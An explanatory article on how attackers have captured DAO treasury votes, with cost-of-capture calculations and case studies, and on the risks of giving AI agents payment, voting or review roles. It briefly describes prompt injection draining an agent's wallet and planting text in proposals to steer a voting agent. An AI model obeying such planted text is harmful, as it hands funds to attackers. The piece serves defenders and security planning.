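# Lessons from attacks on blockchain treasuries for AI agents that control money

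## How a vote moves money on a blockchain, and what an AI agent can be given to do

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain and controls both by vote. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. The programs hold the DAO's treasury, the funds that its decisions can spend. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that DAO treasuries together hold more than $30 billion.

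DAOs have run in public since 2016, and outsiders have robbed many of them by exploiting their voting rules. That record is useful to anyone deciding how much of a treasury to entrust to an AI agent, here meaning a language model that can take actions such as paying, proposing or voting. A DAO's software pays when it receives a valid approval, and in many DAOs nobody checks the payment first for anything unusual. An organisation that gives an agent a wallet is in much the same position, except that a language model gives the approval.

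### An ordinary payment, day by day

Suppose a DAO holds $5 million in its treasury and has issued 1,000,000 governance tokens, which can be traded and carry one vote each. A software team wants a $50,000 grant. The numbers are invented, but the settings are close to those in *How to set up on-chain governance*, OpenZeppelin's guide to a popular set of ready-made voting programs.

On day 0 a supporter of the team submits a proposal for the members to vote on. The proposal's description is text for people to read, such as "Give grant to team". Its payload is the instructions the software runs if the proposal passes, in this case a transfer of $50,000 in dollar-pegged tokens to the team's wallet. The software uses the description only to compute the proposal's identifying number, and it doesn't check that the description matches the payload.

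To keep out junk, many DAOs accept proposals only from people with a minimum amount of voting power. *OpenZeppelin Governor*, a plain-language account by Tally, which ran a widely used voting website, gives 1% of all tokens as a common minimum. At that setting, the supporter needs 10,000 votes.

The next step is a voting delay, which lasts one day in this example. When it ends, the software takes a snapshot that fixes how many tokens each voter can vote with. Someone who buys 30,000 tokens on day 3 cannot use them to vote on this grant. The snapshot also prevents people from voting, passing their tokens to a second wallet and voting again. Holders who would rather not follow every proposal can name a delegate to vote with their tokens. In OpenZeppelin's system, tokens carry no votes until their holder names a delegate, so holders who want to vote in person must first name themselves as delegate.

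Voting runs for seven days. By day 8 the delegates have cast 38,000 votes for the grant and 9,000 against, with another 5,000 abstaining. That is a turnout of 5.2%, which sounds feeble but is close to the 5% average that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in real DAOs. The quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs to be valid, is 4% of all tokens, or 40,000. Under the counting rule in OpenZeppelin's guide, votes in favour and abstentions count towards the quorum and votes against do not. So the total is 43,000 and the grant passes. (Had the abstainers stayed away altogether, it would have failed, 2,000 votes short.)

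The approved payload then goes into a timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution, which in this DAO lasts two days. The timelock program also holds the treasury, so the money cannot leave any other way. The wait gives people who dislike the decision time to withdraw their own funds from the organisation's services. On day 10 anyone can trigger execution, which sends the team its $50,000.

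Real settings can differ a good deal from these. Compound, a lending service whose earlier voting programs were the model for OpenZeppelin's, documents a minimum of 25,000 tokens to propose, three days of voting, a quorum of 400,000 votes and a two-day timelock. Other DAOs skip whole steps. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found eight with no voting delay. Of the 24 that vote on the blockchain itself, nine let a proposal execute as soon as it passes, and the others wait one to three days.

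In the other 24, members vote off the blockchain for free, and the result takes effect only when a multisig acts on it. A multisig is a wallet that pays only when a set number of key holders sign, such as three out of five. The signers are usually well-known members, and they can refuse to sign. Where votes execute automatically, a DAO that wants someone to be able to stop an approved action must add a guardian, which is a person, group or program that can cancel actions but cannot start them. OpenZeppelin offers an optional guardian that can cancel a proposal at any stage.

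A few DAOs use opt-out approval, in which a proposal passes unless enough people object. This suits routine business that nobody wants to vote on. Pahari and colleagues found it in two of the 48 DAOs they studied. They hold that only a chosen authority can start such a proposal, because silence counts as consent and an attacker could otherwise wear members down by making them inspect one harmful request after another.

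### Why a theft in plain sight still goes through

The software checks only that the proposer had enough votes, turnout reached the quorum, yes votes outnumbered no votes and the waiting period has ended. Then it pays, without checking whether the receiving address belongs to a grantee or a thief. ethereum.org's *What is a DAO?* presents this automatic execution as the attraction: nobody can change the rules except by a vote, nobody can spend the money without the group's approval, and a vote that passes authorises its own payment. Pahari and colleagues point out that a malicious proposal also executes if it meets the rules.

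In November 2023, an attacker tried to take the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project that had gone quiet after an earlier hack. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker bought tokens on the open market and proposed to take over the program that held the funds. The proposal was visible to everyone, and after one of the founders publicly asked people to vote against it, enough did to defeat it narrowly. Six days later a second attacker came with more tokens, and the votes against fell short. But a day earlier the defenders had filed their own proposal, which would have put the funds permanently beyond anyone's reach, including their own, and it was due to execute first. Faced with getting nothing, the second attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox proposals. That seems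 fair, because the defenders knew about the theft but could stop it only by outvoting the attacker or making the funds inaccessible.

Little can be done about a bad payment after it executes. A customer who disputes a card payment can ask the card company to help recover it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warns that cryptocurrency payments typically have no such process, and that the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Exceptions are rare. After the theft from The DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum community agreed to undo the damage, and the blockchain split in two as a result. In practice, then, a bad payment has to be stopped before it executes. In the grant example, that leaves only ten days, and a DAO with no voting delay and no timelock would have less time.

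### How attackers have obtained the approval

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents and sorted the methods into four kinds.

Bribery, in which an attacker pays for votes without acquiring the tokens behind them, appeared in 4 incidents. Delegates are an obvious target because they may vote with far more tokens than they own, so they lose little if an attack lowers the token price. However, most have a public reputation to protect.

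Control of tokens is the most common method, with 14 incidents. The attacker buys or borrows enough votes, or has quietly held them all along. The extreme case is the flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower takes and repays within one transaction. In April 2022 an attacker used one to briefly gain a two-thirds majority at Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-pegged token, and caused about $182 million in damage. Beanstalk's rules let a majority of that size execute a proposal immediately. A delay between submission and voting would have made the borrowed votes useless, because the loan has to be repaid within the same transaction.

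Nine incidents involved deception of voters, which Feichtinger and colleagues call attacks on human-computer interaction. The voters either see something other than what will run or have stopped checking. Voters can also be misled without an attacker. For nearly four months in 2021, a bug in Tally's voting website turned votes against proposals into votes in favour, and voters did not notice because the transactions were hard to read. There is no evidence that the bug changed a result, but votes on the blockchain cannot be taken back, so the affected voters could not correct theirs.

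Faulty code also accounts for nine. The flaw can be in the voting programs or in a service connected to them. For example, one DAO's programs let people vote a second time but didn't properly subtract their first vote.

The four counts add up to 36 because 8 of the incidents combined several methods. They should not be read as rates, because Feichtinger and colleagues found their cases by searching the web and asking experts. The list therefore omits thefts that nobody wrote about, and it also includes failed attempts and apparent accidents. Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and judged that a change in the voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. Ten of those involved buying or otherwise acquiring tokens, and six involved bugs in the voting programs. The remaining 12 came from badly designed services, members who did not check what they approved, or bribery, which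 Pahari and colleagues think no voting rules can rule out.

Nearly all the serious flaws that Feichtinger and colleagues found in audit reports concerned code. They had only a small number of such reports, but audits that found nothing critical also leaned toward code. So a clean audit is evidence about code flaws, which played a part in 9 of the 28 incidents. It provides almost no evidence about whether someone can afford to buy the vote or whether the voters understand what they are approving.

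These data end in early 2024, but the attacks continued. Compound was attacked that July, and a run of takeovers followed in the summer of 2026. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven between 9 June and 6 August, on three blockchains, with combined losses of about $22 million. Roughly $20 million of that came from one treasury, BonkDAO's, so the typical loss was much smaller. Blockaid is a security company that sells a defence against takeovers, so it has a reason to make them look frequent. Still, the causes it identifies fit the older cases well: majorities that cost less than the money they unlock, no wait between approval and execution, and proposals that voters cannot read. By its account, none of the summer's attackers had to break any code.

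### The jobs an agent can hold

An AI agent can enter this process at several points, and the danger depends heavily on which.

The most direct job an agent can be given is paying from a wallet. The agent holds a key, or can call on one, and can transfer money without a vote. The ten-day delay in the grant example is absent unless someone adds a wait separately. *Agentic DeFi security*, a 2026 article from Zealynx, a firm that audits such systems, reports that bots built with ElizaOS, a toolkit for making agents, have collectively managed tens of millions in assets. It also reports that a company called aarna Finance runs AI-managed treasuries for DAOs and moves their dollar-pegged tokens between lending services in search of yield. These figures come from the auditor, not the operators, and the article doesn't give the size of any one treasury.

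Zealynx advises people who run such agents to work out the largest payment the agent could make alone, ignoring any limit that exists only in its written instructions. The limit that counts is a spending cap, which is enforced outside the agent and restricts how much it can pay in a given time. An outsider can get around written limits through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and follow it as instructions. In May 2026 a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok lost tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $180,000 in this way, most of which were returned under public pressure.

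An agent that makes proposals writes the payload and the description, and others decide whether to approve them. *Motion to Formally Recognize AI Agents as Participating Members of Sneed DAO* (2026) is a small example, presented as the work of an agent named Jmai. It would let agents that hold voting tokens take part in the DAO on an equal footing with people. The motion does not involve spending any money, though Jmai also sends other users tips in the DAO's token, in amounts that the motion does not state. An outsider cannot tell how much of the idea came from the agent and how much from its builders. This makes little difference to the treasury's safety, because voters have to check the payload either way.

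Voting is the best-documented job for an AI agent so far. *Cybergov V0* (Jedda, 2025) describes a system in which three language models each judge the text of a spending proposal on the Polkadot network, and their answers combine into one vote. According to Wagcom in August 2025, the Web3 Foundation's delegation programme lent the system 200,000 DOT and 5,000 KSM of voting power. DOT and KSM are the tokens of Polkadot and its sister network Kusama. A second agent, GoverNoun AI, received the same amount, while the programme's full delegates received 2 million DOT. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* lists the delegation as now closed, having run from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026.

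The sums refer to votes, and the agents could not spend the tokens. Jedda also tried to limit what a break-in could reach by keeping the key to the main account on a device with no network connection and having the software work through secondary accounts with governance rights. Jedda acknowledges two limitations. The operator could forge what the models read, although the public records would reveal the forgery, and the models judge whether a proposal looks good, not whether the applicants will deliver.

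In a larger experiment on Arbitrum, another blockchain network, Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* set up agents to vote automatically on the network's proposals. Its rationale was that a thousand agents that predict their users' choices with 95% accuracy represent people better than ten humans voting for themselves. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the project involved more than 200 agents and over $204 million in votes, and that its main delegation expired without renewal. The dollar figure here also measures votes, not money under the agents' control.

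The closest example of an agent that reviews proposals and reports to the people who decide is a prototype called SENATE AI, listed in Chainlink's *All projects* among the entries to a 2026 programming contest. It runs a proposal in a simulated copy of the network and compares it with past attacks. Four agents then argue over the risk, and a fifth gives a score from 0 to 100. No treasury depends on the result. Reviewing seems the safest job to give an agent, because a reviewer moves no money, but only as long as voters keep reading proposals themselves. With turnout at 5%, they may not do so for long.

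The last job is stopping payments. Blockaid describes its product Cosigner as joining a multisig as a signer. It simulates each transaction, reads the payload instead of trusting the description, and withholds its signature if the result breaks the customer's rules or looks dangerous. Blockaid doesn't say how much money Cosigner protects. The product it describes is a risk engine, not a language model, so this is an example of a program doing the job and leaves open whether an AI agent could. A co-signer also differs from a guardian because its approval counts towards the payment, and its refusal blocks the payment only if the other signers cannot reach the required number without it. In a wallet that needs three signatures out of five, any three of the other four signers can still approve the payment.

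The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends on the agent's job. A paying agent can lose everything its cap allows before anyone looks. A voting agent with 1% of the votes usually does no harm, but in the invented DAO above, 10,000 votes would have been nearly a fifth of the turnout. An agent with the power to stop payments cannot steal anything, but it can let a theft through or hold up the payroll. How far to trust an agent with a treasury has to be decided separately for each job, by asking what must already be true of the voting rules, the checks on the payload and the limits around the agent before it is given that job.

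## Working out what it costs to capture the decision

A treasury is worth attacking when an attacker can take more with an approval than the approval costs to get. a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, a framework from a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, splits this comparison into three amounts: the value of the attack, the cost of acquiring the votes and the cost of using them. Someone has a reason to attack if the first amount is larger than the other two combined. The market doesn't screen out attackers, because an attacker and a committed supporter both look like buyers willing to pay a rising price.

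The cost of the votes is easy to overstate. Somebody who pays $1 million in bribes has lost $1 million, but somebody who buys $1 million of governance tokens still owns them after the vote and can sell them. Feichtinger and colleagues list what the buyer stands to lose: any fall in the token's price before the sale, plus the fees for trading in and out. A borrower avoids even the price fall, since they hand back the same number of tokens whatever the price, and pays interest instead. So:

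*Net cost = votes bought × fall in price per vote + trading fees + interest on votes borrowed*

The invented DAO that paid the software team has 1,000,000 tokens. Suppose each trades at $10 and the $5 million treasury is all in dollar-pegged tokens. For $600,000, a buyer could get 60,000 tokens, enough to meet the 40,000-vote quorum alone and outvote everyone who took part in the grant vote. The buyer could then take the $5 million. If news of the theft cut the token price by 30%, the buyer would lose $180,000 on the tokens, and if they became worthless, the full $600,000.

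The purchase price is therefore the most a buyer can lose, fees aside. A DAO is exposed whatever happens to the price if its treasury is worth more than a winning stake costs, and it may still be exposed if the treasury is worth less. If the price fell 30%, for example, a winning stake would have to cost more than three times the treasury before the attack lost money.

### What a captured decision can take

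Many treasuries consist largely of the DAO's own token, whose price will probably drop after a theft. Feichtinger and colleagues therefore exclude that token when they judge how attractive a treasury is to attackers. In their sample of 26 DAOs from early 2024, six held less than a tenth of their treasury in other assets, which the researchers take as a sign of lower risk. At the other extreme, one DAO's other assets were worth about five times as much as all the votes that holders had delegated.

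Leaving out the DAO's own tokens altogether probably goes too far, because the largest takeover of 2026 was a theft of such tokens. Counting them at a discount is safer.

An approval can also give access to money that the organisation doesn't own. In 2026 an attacker spent $20,200 on the governance token of Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode. The attacker then won a vote that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million, according to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. They got away with about $1.8 million before network operators halted Neutron and then a much larger connected network. That August, an attacker drained $8.5 million from Term Labs with about $951 worth of votes, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026). A defender who compared the price of votes only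 with the DAO's own funds would have missed most of the money at risk in cases like these.

Some attackers want control for reasons other than taking the treasury, so its balance doesn't predict what control is worth to them. a16z crypto recounts how the founder of a rival blockchain bought 30% of the tokens of Steem, a social-media network, in order to merge it into his own. He won control after a public fight that cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars more in tokens.

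### BonkDAO: a quorum at a fifth of the price

BonkDAO manages funds for BONK, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026 someone submitted a proposal that promised to reform the DAO. The proposal's payload included a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury to a wallet that the proposer controlled.

According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the quorum was 879.95 billion BONK, or 1% of supply. There was no wait between approval and execution, and nobody had to countersign. On 4 and 5 July another wallet bought and borrowed a total of about 882 billion BONK, at a cost QuillAudits puts at around $4.4 million. Voting closed on 6 July with 882.4 billion votes for and 0.71 billion against, and the tokens left the treasury in the same transaction.

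If 879.95 billion tokens are 1% of supply, the whole supply is about 88 trillion, and the 4.43 trillion that left the treasury was about 5% of it. The votes needed for a quorum therefore cost about a fifth of what the treasury lost. The token's price doesn't affect this ratio, because the votes and the treasury consisted of the same token. Anyone could have calculated the ratio beforehand, because the quorum setting and the treasury balance were both public.

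The dollar value of the loss depends on which price one uses. Rekt's *BonkDAO* gives $19.3 million, Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) gives $20.5 million, and QuillAudits gives $21.2 million.

The attacker's net cost was far below $4.4 million. Hypernative, which sells monitoring to DAOs, reports that the attacker withdrew the voting stake afterwards and so paid only the network fee. That leaves out the fall in the token's price. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) reports that the token fell more than 9% that day, and 9% of $4.4 million is about $400,000. The true figure would be lower if the attacker had borrowed part of the stake, though interest would add to it. The $20 million taken was about fifty times the $400,000 estimate.

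Rekt reports that the voting wallet began selling within about an hour and sold $5.3 million of the BONK it had bought. At the prices these accounts imply, the entire stake was worth at most $4.4 million, so the $5.3 million figure either includes other tokens or is wrong. The net-cost formula still predicts a quick sale.

The price would have had to fall by more than 83% to make the attack a loss, because a fall reduces the value of the stolen tokens as well as the stake. If *f* is the fall, the attacker loses *f* × 0.88 trillion tokens' worth on the stake and keeps (1 − *f*) × 4.43 trillion tokens' worth of treasury, both valued at the original price. The two are equal when *f* is 4.43 ÷ (4.43 + 0.88), or 83%. This assumes that the attacker bought every vote and could sell the stolen tokens at the quoted price. The second assumption is doubtful, because selling 5% of a currency's entire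 supply would push its price down a long way. Halborn, another security firm, reports that about $188,000 worth reached an exchange and that the rest went into a multisig with three signers, all linked to the attacker. The cash known to have come out may therefore not have covered what the attacker lost on the stake as the price fell. BonkDAO still lost the tokens, so a defender should plan around the possible loss rather than the thief's profit.

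Votes for and against add up to 883.1 billion, which is 1.004% of supply, and nearly all of them were the attacker's. This tally doesn't support the 2.9% turnout that several accounts blame. A turnout of 2.9% would need a base of about 30 trillion tokens, roughly a third of the supply, and neither QuillAudits nor Rekt mentions such a base. The votes against came to less than a thousandth of 1% of supply. The quorum on this proposal was therefore more than 1,200 times as large as the visible opposition, but it was still far too cheap to meet.

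People disagree about whether this was theft. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, quotes Phil Fogel, co-founder of a blockchain risk firm, calling it "a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value". That isn't quite right, because all BONK together was worth about twenty times the treasury. But the controlling stake was worth less than the treasury, since 1% of the tokens was enough to decide where all the money went. Castro also quotes a lawyer, Patrick Quinn, who thinks a court could order the tokens returned even though the attacker followed the DAO's coded rules. Quinn adds that it may be hard to show that a token buyer owes the DAO the duties a controlling shareholder owes a company. The risk of being sued or prosecuted should be counted in the cost of an attack, but only if the attacker can be identified.

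BonkDAO said it had identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes and had notified law enforcement, and within days it promised a full post-mortem. When Rekt wrote about the attack, nobody had frozen any of the funds or been charged. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public post-mortem or public record of any recovery.

### Borrowed votes, and what a snapshot does about them

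The flash-loan attack on Beanstalk shows that the purchase price of a majority can far exceed the cost of capturing a decision. Feichtinger and colleagues put the loan at about $1 billion, the attacker's profit at about $76 million and the damage at $182 million. The attacker's only cost was the lender's fee, because a flash loan leaves no time for the tokens' price to fall. A defender who treated the size of the loan as the price of a majority would have wrongly concluded that the project was safe, since the loan was more than five times what the attack could destroy. a16z crypto notes that everything happened within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together, and nobody had time to react.

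A snapshot prevents voting with flash-loaned tokens because it counts the tokens each wallet held when an earlier block closed. A flash loan must be repaid in the same block it is taken out, so a voter must have owned the tokens or borrowed them against collateral.

This protection fully blocks flash loan attacks but is weak against nearly everything else. An ordinary loan against collateral lasts as long as the borrower pays interest, so it can easily span a snapshot. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two alleged attempts of this kind from early 2022, one at the lending service MakerDAO and one at Compound. In the MakerDAO case, the suspected borrower returned the tokens after other members noticed, and never voted.

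Buying before the snapshot works as well. At BonkDAO the dates are revealing: QuillAudits and Rekt both place the buying on 4 and 5 July, days after the proposal went up. A snapshot on the day of submission would have excluded those tokens. It would have forced the attacker to buy earlier and hold for longer, at more risk of discovery, but it would not have made 1% of supply any dearer. (According to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*, BonkDAO itself dated the purchases to before the submission. In that case a snapshot would have changed nothing.)

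Buyers who accumulate tokens slowly are even harder to deal with. In March 2024 a security team found that an attacker could take about $150 million from one large DAO, and it disclosed this the following month. *Governance Security Bounty*, a later request by netto.eth to reward the team, says that unknown buyers had been accumulating the token for more than 450 days and had about 2 million tokens in one wallet, when the quorum for that request was 1 million votes. A snapshot would not have caught such a holder, who might equally have been a harmless investor. Because netto.eth was arguing for paying the team, he or she had reason to stress the danger, but the DAO took the warning seriously enough to set up a council that could cancel proposals.

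A snapshot can even lower an attacker's net cost. Once it has recorded voting power, a holder can sell the tokens and still vote, so someone else bears any fall in price. Rules that lock up tokens address this. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes two versions. In one, votes depend on how many tokens a holder has locked and for how long. In the other, a holder who wants to withdraw must first go through a waiting period without votes. The paper counts nine DAOs that use only the first version and six that use only the second. Either can make an attacker hold the stake while the market reacts, which brings the net cost closer to the purchase price. But honest holders also have to tie up their money to vote, so fewer of them may bother.

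The timing of the snapshot matters too. Many DAOs take it one block after a proposal appears, which is enough to stop a flash loan. But in systems where tokens carry no votes until their holder names a delegate, a gap of a few seconds leaves opponents no time to activate their tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found six DAOs in which at least one wallet held more tokens than all holders together had delegated. Such a holder could activate the tokens and propose at once, before opponents could respond. A delay of a day or two gives opponents time to activate their tokens, though it also lets an attacker buy more while other people are watching.

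### The quorum dilemma

The obvious response to BonkDAO is a higher quorum. QuillAudits recommends pricing the quorum against the treasury it unlocks, instead of picking a percentage in isolation. At BonkDAO that would have meant about 5% of supply just to match the purchase price of the votes with the value of the treasury. Since votes can be resold, 5% would not have been enough. If the price had again fallen by only 9%, the attack would have broken even at a quorum of roughly half the supply. (So large a purchase would have moved the market far more, so the real break-even point must be lower, but nobody can say where it lies.)

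Honest voters cannot get near such numbers. The 5% average turnout that Feichtinger and colleagues measured is a share of all tokens, but even among delegated tokens, only 34% voted. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs and found a median turnout of 4.3% of supply. The mean was 9.4% because a few DAOs had much higher turnout. In 11 of the 54, the quorum was higher than the total delegated vote, so those DAOs could approve nothing unless more holders delegated. That protects the money from thieves but also blocks legitimate spending.

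The invented DAO shows how little a quorum can guard on its own. With tokens at $10 and an expected price fall of 30%, each vote costs an attacker $3 net. A payment is safe from a buyer when the votes needed to approve it cost more than the payment is worth:

| Payment | Votes needed before capture stops paying | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 16,667 | 1.7% |
| $150,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
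| $500,000 | 166,667 | 16.7% |
| $3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| $5,000,000 | 1,666,667 | more than exist |

The grant vote drew 52,000 votes. Even if all of them had counted towards the quorum, the largest payment that a quorum could have protected was about $156,000, or 3% of the treasury. The 30% is a guess, and the limit is proportional to it. At 60%, the limit would be about $312,000, or 6% of the $5 million treasury. The table also assumes that the attacker has to buy every vote, but a misleading description could persuade some members to vote for the proposal for free.

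Capturing a decision can cost more than buying enough votes to meet the quorum, because the attacker must also outvote anyone who objects. This protection works only if somebody is watching for proposals. Hypernative describes an attempt earlier in 2026 on hyUSD, a dormant fund built on a platform called Reserve, where monitoring alerted the developers as soon as the proposal appeared. Token holders gathered enough votes against it within 24 hours, and the attacker gave up. Hypernative supplied the monitoring and uses the story to sell it, but the mechanism is plausible and matches the first attempt on Indexed Finance.

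The other is a thin market. Feichtinger and colleagues compared the number of tokens for sale on the two largest decentralised exchanges, which run as programs on the blockchain, with the average number of votes cast. Only two of their 26 DAOs had enough tokens on sale to match that average. They warned that this left out exchanges run by companies, where they could not measure the supply. Rekt reports that BonkDAO's attacker bought tokens on two of those, Bybit and Binance.

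A quorum set as a percentage of token supply adjusts when the DAO issues or destroys tokens, but not when the token's price changes. If the invented DAO's token fell from $10 to $2, the 40,000 votes needed for its quorum would cost $80,000 instead of $400,000, while the treasury would still hold $5 million. Projects in decline are frequent targets because their tokens have lost most of their value but the assets behind them have not.

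An absolute floor, meaning a fixed number of tokens, has the same weakness and can also become impossible to meet. Abracadabra, a lending project whose DAO once oversaw more than $6 billion, had a quorum of 3 billion tokens, but by October 2026 only about 1 billion existed. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the people who could change the setting were former team members whom nobody could reach. A proposal to wind the project down therefore declared a new quorum in its own text of 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000.

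Two wallets voted. One belonged to the proposal's author, who had bought nearly all of its 100 million votes with money that came largely from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other was that treasury wallet, with 296 million votes. The voting website still shows the proposal as rejected, but the team treats it as passed. The quorum was 30% and turnout was nearly 40%, far above what healthy DAOs achieve. A quorum that looks demanding as a percentage can still cost less than a used car to meet. The case also suggests that a treasury's own tokens should never count as votes, because counting them allows the organisation's own assets to be used to capture it.

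The third option is a quorum that rises with the sum at stake, so that a $50,000 grant needs few votes and a payment of half the treasury needs many. a16z crypto recommends something similar, with large quorums for the most significant decisions. The table supports this option for small and medium payments, where a modest turnout is enough, and routine business wouldn't have to meet a quorum set for emergencies. But somebody has to estimate how much each payload can take, which is simple for a transfer and difficult for a change in who controls a program, as at Neutron. Any change of control should therefore count as putting everything the program controls at stake. Payments also have to be added together over a period, or someone could avoid the higher quorum by splitting a large payment into ten small ones. And if the quorum depends on the token's market price, anyone who can push that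 price up for a day can lower the number of votes required.

Even a well-designed rising quorum only shows members that some payments are too large to leave to a vote. Those payments need some other protection. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten token-buying attacks. Five failed, and in each of those, someone trusted could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it.

A count of votes also doesn't show how few people may control them. Madhwal and colleagues were able to compare the quorum with the distribution of votes in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of these the largest single delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. They stress that this doesn't mean the delegate could pass a proposal alone, since others can vote against it. It still matters a good deal for the cost of capture, because an attacker can compare the price of the tokens with the price of influencing one person.

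### The price of steering an agent

That one delegate could be an AI agent to which members of the invented DAO have delegated 10,000 votes. To buy that many votes, an attacker would need $100,000 and would lose about $30,000 of it. The attacker could instead get the agent to vote as the attacker wants, perhaps by planting text in a proposal it will read. If that costs less than $30,000, the delegation has made the whole DAO cheaper to capture, even if the agent votes sensibly the rest of the time.

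The formula for net cost is of little use when an attacker steers an agent. The attacker holds no tokens, so they lose nothing when the price falls, and they pay no interest. In that respect, steering is closer to the attack on Beanstalk, which used borrowed votes, than to the one on BonkDAO, which used bought votes. Failed attempts may also cost little enough to repeat, in which case the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

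The attacker will also look for the cheapest way in, which may not be through the model. An agent acts on instructions from an operator and on data from services the operator chose. Bribing an employee, taking over the account that sets the agent's instructions or corrupting a data source would each get the same approval as manipulating the model. If a stolen password is enough to rewrite the instructions, controlling the agent costs only as much as getting the password, and making the model more robust doesn't raise that cost.

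A defender can look up the price of tokens, but there is no quoted price for steering a particular agent. A test in which the agent resisted shows only that those testers failed with the time and money they had. The amount the agent can move is much easier to establish, because the organisation sets it. If an agent can pay out at most $5,000 a week and a person checks its payments every Friday, about $5,000 is at risk between checks, regardless of how much it costs to steer the agent.

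## Checking what an approved action will really do

Raising the price of votes doesn't help when a misleading description persuades honest members to vote for a theft.

Voters mostly rely on a proposal's description. *How to Hack a DAO*, by the security auditor Neodyme, notes that voting pages also show the payload, but as raw transactions, and that many voters only skim the proposal or copy other voters. Tally sometimes displays a simulated result as well, but *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposer supplies this simulation, so voters cannot confirm that it comes from the payload that will run. People who sign for a wallet may have even less information. *WalletProbe* (2025) found 12 browser wallets that still offered, without a warning, a signing method that displays only an unreadable string, so users couldn't tell whether they were authorising a transfer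 or a vote.

Honest proposers often explain their code badly too. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the text and code of 25,051 proposals in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* and concluded that about 90% failed to give members a consistent account of both. They found no description of the code in 16,497 proposals. One platform, Aragon, accounts for 14,601 of those, but even on Tally only about a quarter of proposals had a complete explanation.

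This carelessness makes attacks harder to spot. Ma and colleagues tested their method on 13 known attacks and it flagged all of them, eight because the attacker hadn't described the code. But the method also flags nine in ten proposals. A missing explanation is a useful warning only in an organisation that normally requires one.

The number of attacks that depend on such mismatches is uncertain. Cai and colleagues judge that mismatches were central to 26 of 33 known attacks, and that those 26 caused losses of about $201 million. That count seems high, because Feichtinger and colleagues put only 9 of their 28 incidents in a wider category that also includes spam and faulty voting websites. Beanstalk's $182 million loss presumably makes up most of the $201 million. The Beanstalk attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it passed because of borrowed votes, which careful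 readers could not have outvoted.

### Tornado Cash: code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' funds to hide where they came from. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its governance tokens and submitted a proposal, claiming that it used the same logic as one the members had already accepted. The members approved it, but the attacker had added a function that could delete the proposal's program. Dotcom writes in *Common Vulnerabilities* that this function looked like a harmless escape hatch. After the vote, the attacker deleted the program and put different code at the same address. The DAO's software had recorded approval of the address, so it ran the new code.

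That code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 legitimate ones, according to Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*. This majority let the attacker withdraw tokens that members had locked up to vote. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker stole 483,000 tokens and swapped most of them for ether worth about $890,000. The token's price fell by more than 36%. Users' deposits in the main service were safe because nobody, including the DAO, could change the programs that held them.

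On 21 May the attacker proposed to undo the takeover. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes for and none against, and ForkLog reports that it returned control to the community. The DAO's recovery depended on the attacker, who could have outvoted the members. One member speculated that the attacker wanted to push the token's price back up. Fortune (2023) suggested that the attacker probably didn't care about control, having already taken much of the money.

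A careful reader could have caught the extra function before the vote, and OpenZeppelin (2023) concluded that reviewers should watch for self-destruct functions in proposals that seem benign. A simulation run before the vote would have helped less. It would have shown only harmless behavior, because the harmful code was not there yet.

The approval must therefore apply only to the exact code that will run. One way to ensure this is to record a fingerprint, a short number computed from the code, when people approve it, and to refuse execution if the fingerprint has changed. The fingerprint must also cover any other program that the approved code relies on, or an attacker could replace that program instead. Ma and colleagues looked for the same weakness in about 120,000 program addresses that past proposals had called, and found none whose code could be deleted and replaced. The weakness therefore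 seems to be rare, but an attacker has used it to take over an entire DAO.

### Synthetify: nobody was reading

The members of Tornado Cash had at least considered the proposal before them, but nobody considered the one at Synthetify, a Solana exchange whose DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues report that an attacker bought enough tokens to outweigh the three largest holders, then submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months. Each was open for seven days, and only the attacker voted on them. In October 2023 the attacker submitted a harmful proposal in the same style, and it passed with no opposing votes.

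Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after 'attack proposal' goes unnoticed* describes ten identical-looking proposals. Nine were empty, and the tenth contained the transfer. Members noticed only after the money was gone. Neodyme explains that the spam let the attacker test whether anyone was paying attention and got people used to ignoring proposals.

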